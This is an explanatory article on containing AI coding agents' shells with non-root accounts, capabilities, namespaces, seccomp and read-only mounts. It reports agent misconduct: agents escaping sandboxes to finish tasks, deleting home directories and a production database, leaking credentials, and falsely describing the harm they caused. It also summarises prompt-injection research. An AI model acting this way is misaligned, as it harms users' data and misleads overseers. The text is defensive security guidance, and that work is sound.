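# Least privilege for AI agent shells and virtual machines

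## What an agent's shell can reach, and why it needs limits

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools in a loop. Many agents have a shell among their tools, the typed-command interface that administrators use to run servers. An agent can use it to install software, run tests, search a disk or delete a directory. Least privilege is the principle that a program should get only the access its job requires. For an agent's shell, this means choosing which files it may read or write, which network addresses it may contact and which keys and passwords it can access, then having the operating system enforce those limits. Restoring a snapshot, which is a saved state of the machine, undoes some of the damage that the limits don't prevent.

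Agents with shells are now common in software work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in which 59% did in April 2026. Most of the evidence below comes from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which usually run on a developer's own computer.

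### From the model to a running process

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends it the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. A session can include hundreds of these rounds.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) distinguishes a harness's built-in tools from its shell tool. A built-in tool for reading files is part of the harness's code, so the harness can check the path and refuse before opening the file. But built-in tools cover a fixed list of operations, and agents use the shell for everything else. When an agent uses the shell, the harness passes on a line of text, and other programs carry out the operation.

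Those programs run as processes, which cannot access a disk or network card directly. A process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel allows or refuses every request to use files, the network or memory. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel checks the file's permissions against the user account the process runs under. This check is the same whether a person or a language model chose the command.

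Zhong and colleagues use the example of `cargo build`, the ordinary command for compiling a project in the Rust language. The developer approves the command, which looks harmless, and the harness starts a shell under the developer's account. The shell starts cargo, which compiles the project and the libraries it depends on. Some libraries include a build script, a small program that cargo runs during the build. A new process normally runs under the same account as the process that started it, so a build script written by a stranger runs with the developer's full authority. Because the script runs as the owner of the developer's files, the kernel lets it read the developer's private SSH key (a file used to log in to other machines) and change the start-up file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal.

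In NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the company's AI Red Team, which attacks such systems in order to test them, draws the practical conclusion. The harness can inspect a tool call before it runs, but once a subprocess has started, the harness can neither see what it does nor control it. Controls at the level of the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. ("Sandbox" is the general word for any enforced limit on what a set of processes can reach.)

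The operating system offers several ways to limit what an agent's shell can reach. A namespace is a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of mounts, users, processes or network. A mount attaches a directory tree at a path, so if the developer's home directory isn't mounted inside the namespace, a process there can't read the SSH keys stored in it. A container is a group of processes in their own namespaces. It still shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a process escape the container.

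A virtual machine, or VM, is a simulated computer with its own kernel, run by a program on the host called a hypervisor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the VM that the company's engineers built for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. This VM has its own Linux kernel, filesystem and list of processes. The only host files it contains are those in the folder the user selected and the agent's settings folder.

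### Least privilege and two companion principles

The principle of least privilege is much older than language models. Engineers still use the formulation that Saltzer and Schroeder gave in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), material for a university course on computer security, reproduces the page where they list eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Three of the eight apply directly to an agent's shell.

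Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. They add that when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit if only a few hold it. Their argument applies even when there is no attacker, which matters for agents, as the incident data below will show.

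Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They favor it because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, which somebody soon reports, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow improper access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. An allowlist of network destinations follows this principle, but a list of forbidden commands does not.

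Complete mediation requires the system to check "every access to every object". It must do so during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running, and it needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed. Agent harnesses do this constantly. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt in which Codex asks to edit one word in one file and offers to stop asking about `sed -i`. A user who accepts that offer gives lasting approval to a command that can edit any file the account may write.

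Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent's shell than to a mail server. An administrator can list what a mail server needs because it has one job, but a shell has no fixed job, and the agent works out its steps as it goes. Zhong and colleagues conclude from their reports that fixed policies written in advance suit such work badly, because loose ones permit harm and strict ones block tasks until users turn the protection off. An agent's privileges therefore have to depend on the task, with a way to grant an exception when the task turns out to need one.

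### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's engineers sort the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Misuse can be deliberate, but it can also be careless, as when someone asks the agent to get around an annoying check or tells it to run a destructive command they do not understand.

Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Often it is a mistake. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as shorthand for that directory. In other cases, a model works around a restriction to finish its task. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox for this reason. The company expects better models to make fewer obvious mistakes but to become more skilled at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid, so we can't safely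 assume that limits will become less necessary as models improve.

Outside attackers can target the harness or the tools by conventional means, but they can also use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent will follow them. A model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured how often hidden instructions of this kind appear on GitHub. They found 47 attacks on other people's agents among roughly 145 million issues, pull requests, comments and README files. The rate in issues, pull requests and comments was about one in 3.3 million items.

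Such attacks are rare, but more than half of those in issues and pull requests targeted the project's own automated agents, which often hold write access or secrets. When Nakibly and Babo replayed those attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. They searched only for text that human readers cannot see, so their count excludes instructions in plain view.

There is some disagreement about how much each source contributes. NVIDIA's team calls prompt injection the primary threat and leaves inaccurate model output out of its guidance. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives a different picture, based on a catalogue of 199 incidents. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 76 were prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, two were prompt injection and 62 had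 no attacker.

In a typical case from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. According to the report, the cause was that development work and the live site shared a database. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation offline, with tests that reset a table in the shared database, and asked current models to fix a bug. In about half of the sessions, the models ran the tests and wiped the production records. In 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database, every record survived. Across 108 recreated cases, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the reported cause was removed.

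The two views can be reconciled because NVIDIA's team ranks threats by what an adversary could achieve, while Wang and colleagues count incidents that people have noticed and reported. A successful credential theft may go unnoticed and so be missing from their count. Their catalogue also includes only cases in which an action the agent chose caused the harm, so it is a poor guide to harm caused by careless users. Still, limits designed only against attackers would address the smaller part of the recorded harm.

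A limit on access can prevent harm whatever the cause. Anthropic's engineers note that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be taken from it, whether the user, the model or an attacker is at fault. If the agent's shell had held no password for the Replit database, the database would have survived in all three cases.

### What 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Before designing it, they collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive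 action.

The researchers then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (someone demonstrated a working attack) and 83 weaknesses (a flaw with no demonstrated effect). They read 100 reports by hand to define categories for impact and cause. An agent then labeled all 290, including the first 100 as a cross-check, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports where the answer is unknown.

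| Impact in the study by Zhong and colleagues | Share of reports with a known answer |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | overwrote or corrupted files 44%; deleted files 39%; leaked secrets 17% |
| Harm outside the project directory | 42% (system files 15%, user files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How the agent reacted | carried on as if nothing had happened 68%; admitted the harm 21%; gave a false account 11% |
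| When the user noticed | at once 83%; later 10%; never 8% |
| Recovery | impossible 40% (total loss 23%, partial loss 17%); easy 31%; possible with substantial effort 29% |

The second row is probably the most useful for someone configuring a shell. Agents had erased home directories, destroyed documents in cloud folders and, in one attempt to fix a missing header file, removed a set of compilers. Letting the shell write only inside its workspace would prevent much of this. It would not help in the other 58% of cases, where the harm stayed within the project and the agent needed write access to do its work. In those cases users need a way to undo the damage, and the last row suggests how often they lacked one. The leaks need a third kind of measure, because restoring files does not make a stolen key secret again.

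Developers cannot use these percentages to estimate how likely an agent is to delete something, because public reports are not a random sample of agent sessions and nobody knows how many sessions went by without incident. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub Copilot do not establish that one product is more dangerous than the other, since the counts also depend on how many people use each and where they complain. The mix of harms is probably skewed too, because people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a leak, which may never be noticed. The cases that the affected user never noticed came to the study through security researchers.

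Wang and colleagues counted different events by different rules and also found data loss to be the most common real-world harm, with 32 of 72 cases, compared with 10 of data disclosure. This partly supports the general pattern, but the two collections draw on overlapping public sources and share a bias towards visible damage.

### Why instructions, filters and prompts fall short

The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent what to avoid, but models sometimes fail to follow explicit instructions. Zhong and colleagues count 56 reports of this. The model ignored the instruction in 38 of them and lost it in 28, with some reports in both groups. An instruction can be lost when a long session outgrows the model's context window and the harness condenses the earlier part. A better model may stop ignoring instructions, but it can't follow one that has been dropped from its context.

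When Wang and colleagues followed each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But someone has to know the hazard beforehand to write such a warning, and people who know that their tests will wipe the live database can usually separate the tests from the database instead.

With command filters, the next step up, the harness compares each command with a list of patterns, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. Zhong and colleagues found default lists of 120 rules or more in several products, with thousands of lines of code behind them. These filters check the text of a command, but the harm comes from its effect. Many commands can have the same effect, so someone who wants to prevent deletion must block `rm`, `unlink`, the delete option of `find`, Python's `os.remove` and any script that calls one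 of these. The same command can also have many effects, depending on its arguments and the files it finds. For example, whether `cargo build` is harmful depends on what is in the project.

A list of forbidden commands violates the 1975 principle of refusing by default, and a filter that checks only the outermost command doesn't meet the 1975 principle of complete mediation. Zhong and colleagues attribute 52 reports to filters that didn't account for commands' effects. In another 77, the shell bypassed a rule that applied only to the built-in tools. NVIDIA's team regards command lists as redundant where the operating system enforces proper limits, and keeps them only as a backstop in case someone has misconfigured the sandbox.

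The remaining check is the user's approval. Claude Code originally asked for permission before writes, shell commands and network access, and Anthropic's telemetry showed that users approved about 93% of the prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. But Anthropic's engineers also observed that the more prompts people see, the less attention they give to each.

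Other studies suggest the same. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who did not, so awareness does not seem to prevent it. These findings are self-reports from a sample of volunteers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn harness designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

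Letting people set standing rules instead of reviewing each action has not obviously helped. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the request. Participants who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less of this overreach than those who reviewed each action. The rule they chose was "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under their rules. Reviewing each action worked better in this study, but 18 prompts in a day is a much lighter load than hundreds in a coding session.

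Even an alert reviewer may not have enough information to tell what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues set up eleven small projects in which a routine command, such as a formatter or a clean-up script, also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code in its normal form failed to prevent the damage in ten of them. If the agent cannot tell what a command will do with the project open, a tired developer reading one line of text is unlikely to. Anthropic now offers a mode in which a second model reviews commands in the user's place. It misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and the company describes it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

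Unlike the filter and the reviewer, the kernel receives the name of any file about to be deleted on the machine, because every deletion ends in a system call that names the file, whatever command the agent picks and however many programs stand in between. The kernel can refuse that call, so a limit there applies equally to `rm`, Python and a build script. Such a limit can also block legitimate work, and it doesn't ensure that permitted changes are wise. The kernel first checks the account the process runs under, and on many machines that account can do far more than any coding task requires.

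## Running the shell as a non-root user

Linux identifies each account by a number, the user ID, and each group of accounts by a group ID. Every process has a user ID, a main group and a list of further groups, and every file has one owner and one group. The kernel compares these numbers to decide whether the process gets the owner's permissions, the group's or everyone else's. On most Linux installations, the first ordinary account has user ID 1000.

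Root (user ID 0) traditionally bypasses the kernel's permission checks. A mistaken `rm -rf` run as root can delete the operating system along with the project. With its permission prompts turned off, Claude Code will not start as root on Linux or macOS, and Anthropic tells users to run it under a non-root account even inside a container or VM.

### Capabilities

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into capabilities, which an administrator can grant or withhold separately. The Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, part of the reference manual for the kernel's interfaces, lists 41 of them. These eight matter most for an agent's shell:

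| Capability | What it lets a process do |
|---|---|
| CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | read, write and execute files whatever their permissions |
| CAP_CHOWN | change the owner of any file |
| CAP_SETUID | take on any user ID |
| CAP_KILL | stop other users' processes |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE | inspect and alter the memory of any process |
| CAP_NET_ADMIN | change network interfaces, routes and firewall rules |
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | load code into the kernel |
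| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | mount filesystems and perform dozens of unrelated operations |

A process that has dropped all capabilities can do none of these things. This rarely interferes with coding work, because compilers, test runners and git mostly handle files that belong to the user running them. The Linux man-pages call CAP_SYS_ADMIN "the new root" because so many of the kernel's checks depend on it. Granting it to fix one failing command restores much of the privilege that the other restrictions removed.

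A root shell can regain capabilities that its launcher dropped. The kernel checks a process's "effective" set, but refills that set from the "bounding" set when a root process starts a new program. A shell does this for almost every command, so if the launcher emptied only the effective set, the capabilities would return with the first command that starts a program. The launcher therefore has to empty the bounding set, which no process can refill, and the "inheritable" set, which can also pass capabilities on. Docker empties both sets when the operator uses `--cap-drop=ALL`.

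A root process without capabilities still runs as user 0, which owns nearly all the system's programs and settings, so the kernel lets the process overwrite them. An agent's shell needs to run under an ordinary user ID as well as drop its capabilities.

### Closing the way back to root

An ordinary user can gain root's power through a setuid program, which runs with the user ID of the file's owner instead of the person who started it. The best-known example is `sudo`, which starts as root and then checks whether the caller may proceed. If the agent's account can use `sudo` without a password, the agent can become root at any time. A flaw in any other root-owned setuid program could also give the agent root's power. Emptying the capability bounding set does not fully solve this, because the setuid program would still run as user 0, which owns root's files.

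The `no_new_privs` flag prevents a process from gaining privileges by starting a program. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, any process can set the flag on itself, every process it starts inherits it, and none of them can unset it. Once the flag is set, the kernel ignores the setuid mark, so `sudo` starts as the ordinary user and fails. The kernel also ignores capabilities attached to program files, which can otherwise grant privileges too. In Docker, the option `--security-opt no-new-privileges` sets the flag.

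The flag only applies when a program starts. A process that already holds CAP_SETUID can still change its user ID with a direct system call, so the launcher must give up root as well as set the flag. The flag also does not stop a process from requesting actions from a service that already runs as root.

The flag has another limitation on a developer's own machine. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it protects a user ID from this kind of attack if every process running under that ID has it set. Otherwise, an attacker can attack a process without it. A developer's editor and terminal don't normally have the flag set, and an agent running under the same account can often change the files they load.

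### Root inside a user namespace

Some programs refuse to run unless they are root. A user namespace lets a process be root in its own view while the host treats it as an ordinary user. The kernel keeps a map between the two sets of numbers. The Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* describe each line of the map as three numbers: the first ID inside, the first ID outside and the length of the range. For example:

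`0 100000 65536`

This line maps the 65,536 IDs from 0 to 65535 inside the namespace to IDs 100000 to 165535 on the host. Each host ID is the namespace ID plus 100,000, so user 0 inside is user 100000 on the host, and user 1000 inside is user 101000.

The kernel converts a process's user ID to the matching host ID before it checks access to a file. Suppose the operator mounts a host folder that only its owner, host user 1000, can write to. Root inside the namespace can't write there, because the kernel treats it as host user 100000. If the agent lists the folder, the owner appears as 65534, the default number Linux displays for an owner outside the map.

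Root inside a new user namespace starts with every capability, but those capabilities apply only to resources the namespace governs. Root can override permissions on a file if the file's owner and group are both mapped into the namespace. It can mount a temporary filesystem in its own mount namespace, but it can't set the system clock, load a kernel module or create a device.

A process needs CAP_SETUID on the host to write a map like the one above. Without it, a developer with user ID 1000 can map only that ID, for example with `0 1000 1`. Root inside the namespace is then the same user as the developer outside, and has the developer's full access to any file visible inside. Rootless Docker, which runs without a root service, gets longer ranges of IDs from `/etc/subuid`, a file where the administrator assigns them to users.

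The table compares the four combinations, using the longer map for the two rows with a user namespace.

| Process | User ID on the host | Capabilities | If it reaches a host file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root in an ordinary container | 0 | those the container software leaves it | the host treats it as root |
| Root in a user namespace | 100000 | all, within the namespace only | it has the access of an unrelated user |
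| User 1000 in an ordinary container | 1000 | normally none | it may have the developer's own access |
| User 1000 in a user namespace | 101000 | normally none | it has the access of an unrelated user |

The third row is easy to overlook. An ordinary container uses the same user IDs as the host, and images often assign ID 1000 to their non-root user. If the developer also has ID 1000, a mount that exposes too much of the host gives the agent the same access to those files as the developer. Choosing an ID that no host user has avoids this. The rows with a user namespace require that nothing else use the same ID range, because two containers with the same map could alter each other's files.

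These distinctions matter less in a VM, because root there controls only the VM's own kernel. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five sandbox products with their default settings and found that two of the VM-based ones, arrakis and microsandbox, run the agent's code as root with every capability. That's defensible if the hypervisor enforces all the important limits. But root can remove a firewall rule or a read-only mount that exists only inside the VM, so limits set there hold only if the agent runs as a non-root user.

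### The cost of letting anyone create a namespace

Since Linux 3.8, ordinary users have been able to create user namespaces and, within them, the other kinds of namespace. This lets a developer sandbox an agent without an administrator's help. Claude Code's built-in sandbox on Linux uses bubblewrap, a small program that creates sandboxes this way.

The disadvantage is that ordinary users can now reach kernel code that was once reserved for root, such as the code that configures firewalls. An attacker who starts with no privileges can then exploit a bug in that code. *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* (Loutfi, 2023) cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits required unprivileged user namespaces. Those exploits came from a program that pays researchers to break Linux, so the figure doesn't measure how often real attackers use this route. It does suggest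 that closing the route would remove a large class of attacks.

Ubuntu, Debian and Arch Linux patch the kernel to add a switch that disables unprivileged user namespaces across the whole machine. Ubuntu notes that the main kernel developers have not accepted this patch. Desktop environments and container software rely on these namespaces, and Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes the switch as suitable only for emergencies.

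Ubuntu's newer approach relies on AppArmor, a part of the kernel that applies an administrator's rules to individual programs. Since Ubuntu 23.10 introduced the restriction, an ordinary program can create a user namespace only if its AppArmor profile permits it. The security company Qualys later found three ways around this. Ubuntu does not class them as vulnerabilities, because a program that uses them gains no more than most distributions already allow, and it argues that an imperfect restriction is better than none. That seems right for a general-purpose desktop, but someone running an agent shouldn't rely on the restriction to contain the agent.

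Ubuntu's restriction on unprivileged user namespaces can also stop an agent's sandbox from starting. In Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, an entry in Ubuntu's bug tracker, the developers planned no profile for bubblewrap in version 24.04 because it can launch any program in a new namespace, so exempting it would in effect exempt everything. An administrator can add a purpose-built profile, which is a much narrower change than turning off the restriction for the whole machine.

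Another option is a sandbox that needs neither root nor a user namespace. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one built on Landlock, a kernel feature that lets an ordinary process limit its own access to files, TCP ports and some communication with other processes. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command on the developers' workstation. It requires Linux 6.12 or later, and Wang and Zheng don't claim that it protects against flaws in the kernel. For hostile code from several customers on one machine, they recommend a microVM, a virtual machine with very few simulated devices.

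### Filtering system calls

Seccomp, short for "secure computing", limits the kernel code a process can reach. The launcher installs a filter, and the kernel runs it each time the process makes a system call. The filter can allow the call, return an error, kill the process or refer the decision to a supervising program. Programs that the process starts inherit the filter.

An ordinary user can install a seccomp filter only after setting no_new_privs. Without this rule, an attacker could run a setuid program under a filter that interferes with its system calls. For example, the filter could make the call that gives up root return success without taking effect, so the program would continue running as root.

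A seccomp filter receives the system call's number and the raw values of its arguments. When a program opens a file, the argument holds only the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read the text stored there. Seccomp can therefore block all mounting or all debugging, but it can't let a program read one file and block it from reading another.

Docker's default filter disables about 44 of more than 300 system calls, and Docker describes it as "moderately protective". When Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked the filter in May 2026, it allowed 361 calls unconditionally and another 65 under certain conditions. They also found that the filter for Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs, allows only 55. Firecracker only runs microVMs, so its developers can list the calls it needs. An agent's shell may have to run a compiler, a database and a web browser in the same session, so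 its filter has to allow many more calls.

Even a loose filter is useful. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes an earlier study in which about 57% of 88 common container exploits succeeded against containers with default settings. According to the survey, capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control (rules such as AppArmor's) did more to prevent attackers from gaining privilege than the container's namespaces did. Seccomp can also ease the trade-off over user namespaces, because the launcher can create the namespace it needs and then install a filter that prevents the agent's processes from creating more. Chrome and some other programs use user namespaces for their own sandboxes, so an agent that tests web pages may need an exception.

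Not every sandbox product includes these protections. Daytona, one of the five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, starts its containers in Docker's "privileged" mode, which turns off the default seccomp filter and AppArmor. The operator can turn them back on only by changing Daytona's source code. None of the five placed the process that runs the sandbox in a user namespace by default, although four let the operator add one.

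### Limits on memory, processes and time

A non-root user can still make a machine unusable. A test with an infinite loop may fill the memory, and a script that keeps starting copies of itself may use up the available process IDs. Linux prevents this with control groups (cgroups), which limit a group of processes as a whole. When the group exceeds its memory limit and the kernel can't reclaim enough, the kernel kills one or more of its processes. When the group reaches its process limit, it can't start another process. A processor limit slows the group down so that other programs can still run.

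An administrator can set older per-process limits with the shell's `ulimit` command, without a cgroup. But the memory limit applies to each process separately, so a program can exceed the intended total by starting more processes. The limit on the number of processes counts everything running under the same user ID. If the agent uses the developer's account, it shares this limit with the developer's editor and browser. A process with CAP_SYS_RESOURCE can raise or override several of these limits, which is another reason to drop capabilities.

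Sandlock enforces resource limits without cgroups by intercepting the system calls that request memory or start processes. In a test with a 64-megabyte memory limit, it killed a program that tried to use more. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code but say cgroups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

The harness should usually enforce time limits, because a limit on processor time never stops a command that is waiting for input or a network reply. When the time runs out, the harness should kill every process the command started. Killing only the shell can leave a server or a download running in the background, and it may keep changing files after the agent has moved to its next step.

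### Why the agent needs its own account

Even with all of these measures, a non-root process can still do anything its user can do. The build script that could read a developer's SSH key and the agents that erased home directories needed only the developer's ordinary permissions.

Groups can extend those permissions much further. Members of the `docker` group can control the Docker service, which normally runs as root and can mount any part of the host's disk into a container, so membership is equivalent to root access. Setting no_new_privs doesn't help because the Docker service already has its privileges. Members of the `disk` group can read and write the raw disk, which bypasses file permissions. The `sudo` group, called `wheel` on some systems, usually lets its members run any command as root. Developers often belong to one or more of these groups, and processes they start inherit the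 membership. An operator should run `id` inside the agent's shell to list its groups, since they may differ from those in the developer's terminal.

The remedy is a separate account for the agent, with its own user ID, an empty home directory, no `sudo` rights and no access to powerful groups. NVIDIA's red team recommends running the editor and everything it starts under a separate user where possible. The kernel then applies its ordinary ownership checks between the agent and the developer. Separate accounts also make it practical to set `no_new_privs` on everything that runs under the agent's ID, because the developer's own terminal no longer runs under that ID.

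It's better to run the whole harness under the agent's non-root account than only the shell, because otherwise the harness's built-in file tools keep the developer's access. However, the agent's commands can then read the harness's login details unless the operator stores them elsewhere.

To share the project, the developer can create a group for the two accounts and give it write access to the workspace, with a default that extends this access to new files. If the shell runs as user 1000 in a user namespace with the map from the earlier example, the workspace must grant access to host user 101000. Alternatively, a newer kind of mount, called an ID-mapped mount, can translate the file owners' IDs. Making the workspace writable by everyone, a common temptation when permission errors appear, lets every account on the machine change the project.

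An agent running under a separate account can still read any file that all users may read. Some systems let any user read home directories by default, so the operator also has to restrict which files the agent can see.

### Installing packages without root

The most common practical objection is that agents need to install software. Language tools often don't need root, because `npm` and `cargo` can install into the project or the user's home directory, and Python's `pip` can do the same in a virtual environment. System package managers such as Ubuntu's `apt` need root because they write to root-owned directories and run each package's installation scripts as root. They also change file owners and switch between user IDs, so they can fail even for root if the operator has dropped all capabilities.

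The usual answer is to install system packages when building the image, the prepared set of files from which a container or VM starts. A short Docker build file looks like this:

```
FROM ubuntu:24.04
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y git build-essential python3-venv
RUN useradd --create-home --uid 2000 agent
USER agent
```

Docker runs the second and third lines as root. The last line makes every later command run as `agent`, including the agent's shell when the container starts. The user ID is 2000 so that it is unlikely to match the developer's ID on the host.

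Sometimes a task needs a package that nobody foresaw. The agent can request it, and a person or an automated process with a list of approved packages can rebuild the image. This is slow, but it leaves a record of what changed. If an agent often needs new packages, the operator can instead give it root inside a disposable VM or a user namespace. The namespace's map must cover the user and group IDs of system accounts as well as the agent's own. With the single-entry map that an ordinary user can write, `apt` will often fail because it tries to assign files to system accounts whose IDs aren't in the map.

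Rebuilding the image could also let the agent get around the non-root restriction. The build file is often in the project, where the agent can edit it, and Docker will run whatever commands it contains as root during the build. A person should review changes to that file before anything rebuilds the image.

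## Read-only mounts and a writable workspace

A mount namespace limits the files an agent can see by giving its processes a smaller directory tree than the host's, no matter which account they run under. The operator chooses what appears at each path and whether the agent can write there.

### How a mount namespace works

Linux uses a list of mounts to present every disk and temporary filesystem as part of one tree that starts at `/`. When a process opens `/home/ana/app/main.py`, the kernel follows the path one name at a time and moves into a different mount wherever one begins. Each mount namespace has its own list, so processes in different namespaces can open the same path and reach different files.

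A launcher creates a new namespace and changes its mounts before starting the agent's shell. It mostly uses two kinds of mount. A bind mount attaches an existing file or directory at a path without copying it, so an edit through a writable bind mount changes the real file on the host. A tmpfs is a filesystem in memory that starts empty and disappears when the sandbox closes. Either kind hides whatever was already at that path. The hidden files stay on the disk, but a process in the namespace can't reach them by that path.

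"Read-only" is a property of the mount, not the file. If a process tries to write through a read-only mount, the kernel returns the error "Read-only file system", even if the process owns the file. But the same file may be writable through another mount, so the operator has to make sure the agent has no writable path to it.

The agent can't simply remove these mounts. Unmounting requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which bubblewrap drops before it starts the command. A process could regain that capability by creating another user namespace, but the kernel locks the mounts that namespace inherits, so the process still can't uncover a hidden directory or make a read-only mount writable.

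### A bubblewrap example

Suppose a developer's home directory is `/home/ana`, and the agent is to work on the project in `/home/ana/app`. Bubblewrap carries out its file options in the order they appear:

```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --unshare-pid --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --tmpfs /run --tmpfs /tmp \
  --tmpfs /home/ana \
  --bind /home/ana/app /home/ana/app \
  --ro-bind /home/ana/app/.git /home/ana/app/.git \
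  --ro-bind /home/ana/app/.vscode /home/ana/app/.vscode \
  --chdir /home/ana/app \
  bash
```

The first option mounts the whole disk read-only. The agent can still use the compilers in `/usr` and the settings in `/etc`, but it can't change them. With this option alone, it could still read the developer's home directory.

The next two lines replace a few system directories. The new `/proc` lists only the sandbox's own processes, and the new `/dev` contains a few harmless devices. The empty `/run` and `/tmp` hide most of the sockets through which programs contact services on the same machine. Hiding them matters because a read-only mount doesn't stop a process from connecting to a socket. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a sandboxed command access to the host.

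Then `--tmpfs /home/ana` covers the home directory with an empty one, hiding the SSH keys, browser profiles and other projects. Programs can still write caches and settings there, but these are lost when the sandbox closes.

The `--bind` option adds the project as a writable directory. Bubblewrap looks up the option's first path in the host's tree, so it finds the project even though the empty home directory covers it in the sandbox. Finally, two read-only mounts cover `.git`, which holds the project's history and Git's settings, and `.vscode`, which holds settings for the Visual Studio Code editor.

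The order of these lines matters. If the workspace line came before the line for the empty home directory, the home directory would cover the workspace. Bubblewrap would then create a temporary `/home/ana/app` to hold the mounts for `.git` and `.vscode`. The agent would start there without the project's other files, and any new file it wrote would vanish when the sandbox closed. A worse mistake is to put the lines for `.git` and `.vscode` before the workspace line. The writable workspace would then cover both read-only mounts. The agent would work normally, with no error message, but it could write to both directories.

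Coding agents avoid this problem by letting users write rules in any order. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, dated 2 July 2026, the rule for the more specific path takes precedence, so a user can deny access to `~/Documents` and still allow writing in `~/Documents/codex`. If two rules name the same path, `deny` takes precedence over `write`, and `write` over `read`.

The command above fails if the project has no `.vscode` directory. Bubblewrap's `--ro-bind-try` option skips a missing path, but then the agent can create the directory and fill it. Claude Code's Linux sandbox puts an empty read-only placeholder at a missing file's path while a command runs. If something kills the session before it removes the placeholder, Claude Code can't save settings to that path until the user deletes the placeholder.

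It's also safer to mount the whole of `.git` read-only than only the hooks inside it. The kernel prevents a process from renaming a directory that is a mount point, but not a writable directory that contains one. An operator who protects only part of `.git` should test whether a command can move `.git` and put a new directory in its place.

Docker can produce a similar view with `--read-only` for the root filesystem, `--tmpfs` for temporary directories, and a bind mount for the project. The container starts from an image, so the developer's home directory isn't there unless the operator mounts it. Without `--read-only`, changes outside the mounts go into a copy-on-write layer that Docker deletes with the container.

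### Hiding files from the agent

A read-only mount prevents an agent from damaging files but not from disclosing their contents. Anthropic reports that in a red-team exercise in February 2026, Claude Code sent cloud credentials from an employee's home directory to an outside server in 24 of 25 attempts. Making the credentials file read-only would not have prevented this, because the agent only had to read it. The operator has to hide such files or deny the agent access to them.

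An operator can start with the whole disk and hide the places that hold secrets. Most tools then work without further setup, but the operator has to know all of those places, including backups and mounted drives. The alternative is to start with an empty tree and add only what the task needs. In the bubblewrap example, this means replacing `--ro-bind / /` with separate mounts for `/usr` and a few other system paths. This follows the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults, because forgetting a directory makes a tool fail rather than exposing a secret.

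Codex supports the stricter approach through a named profile:

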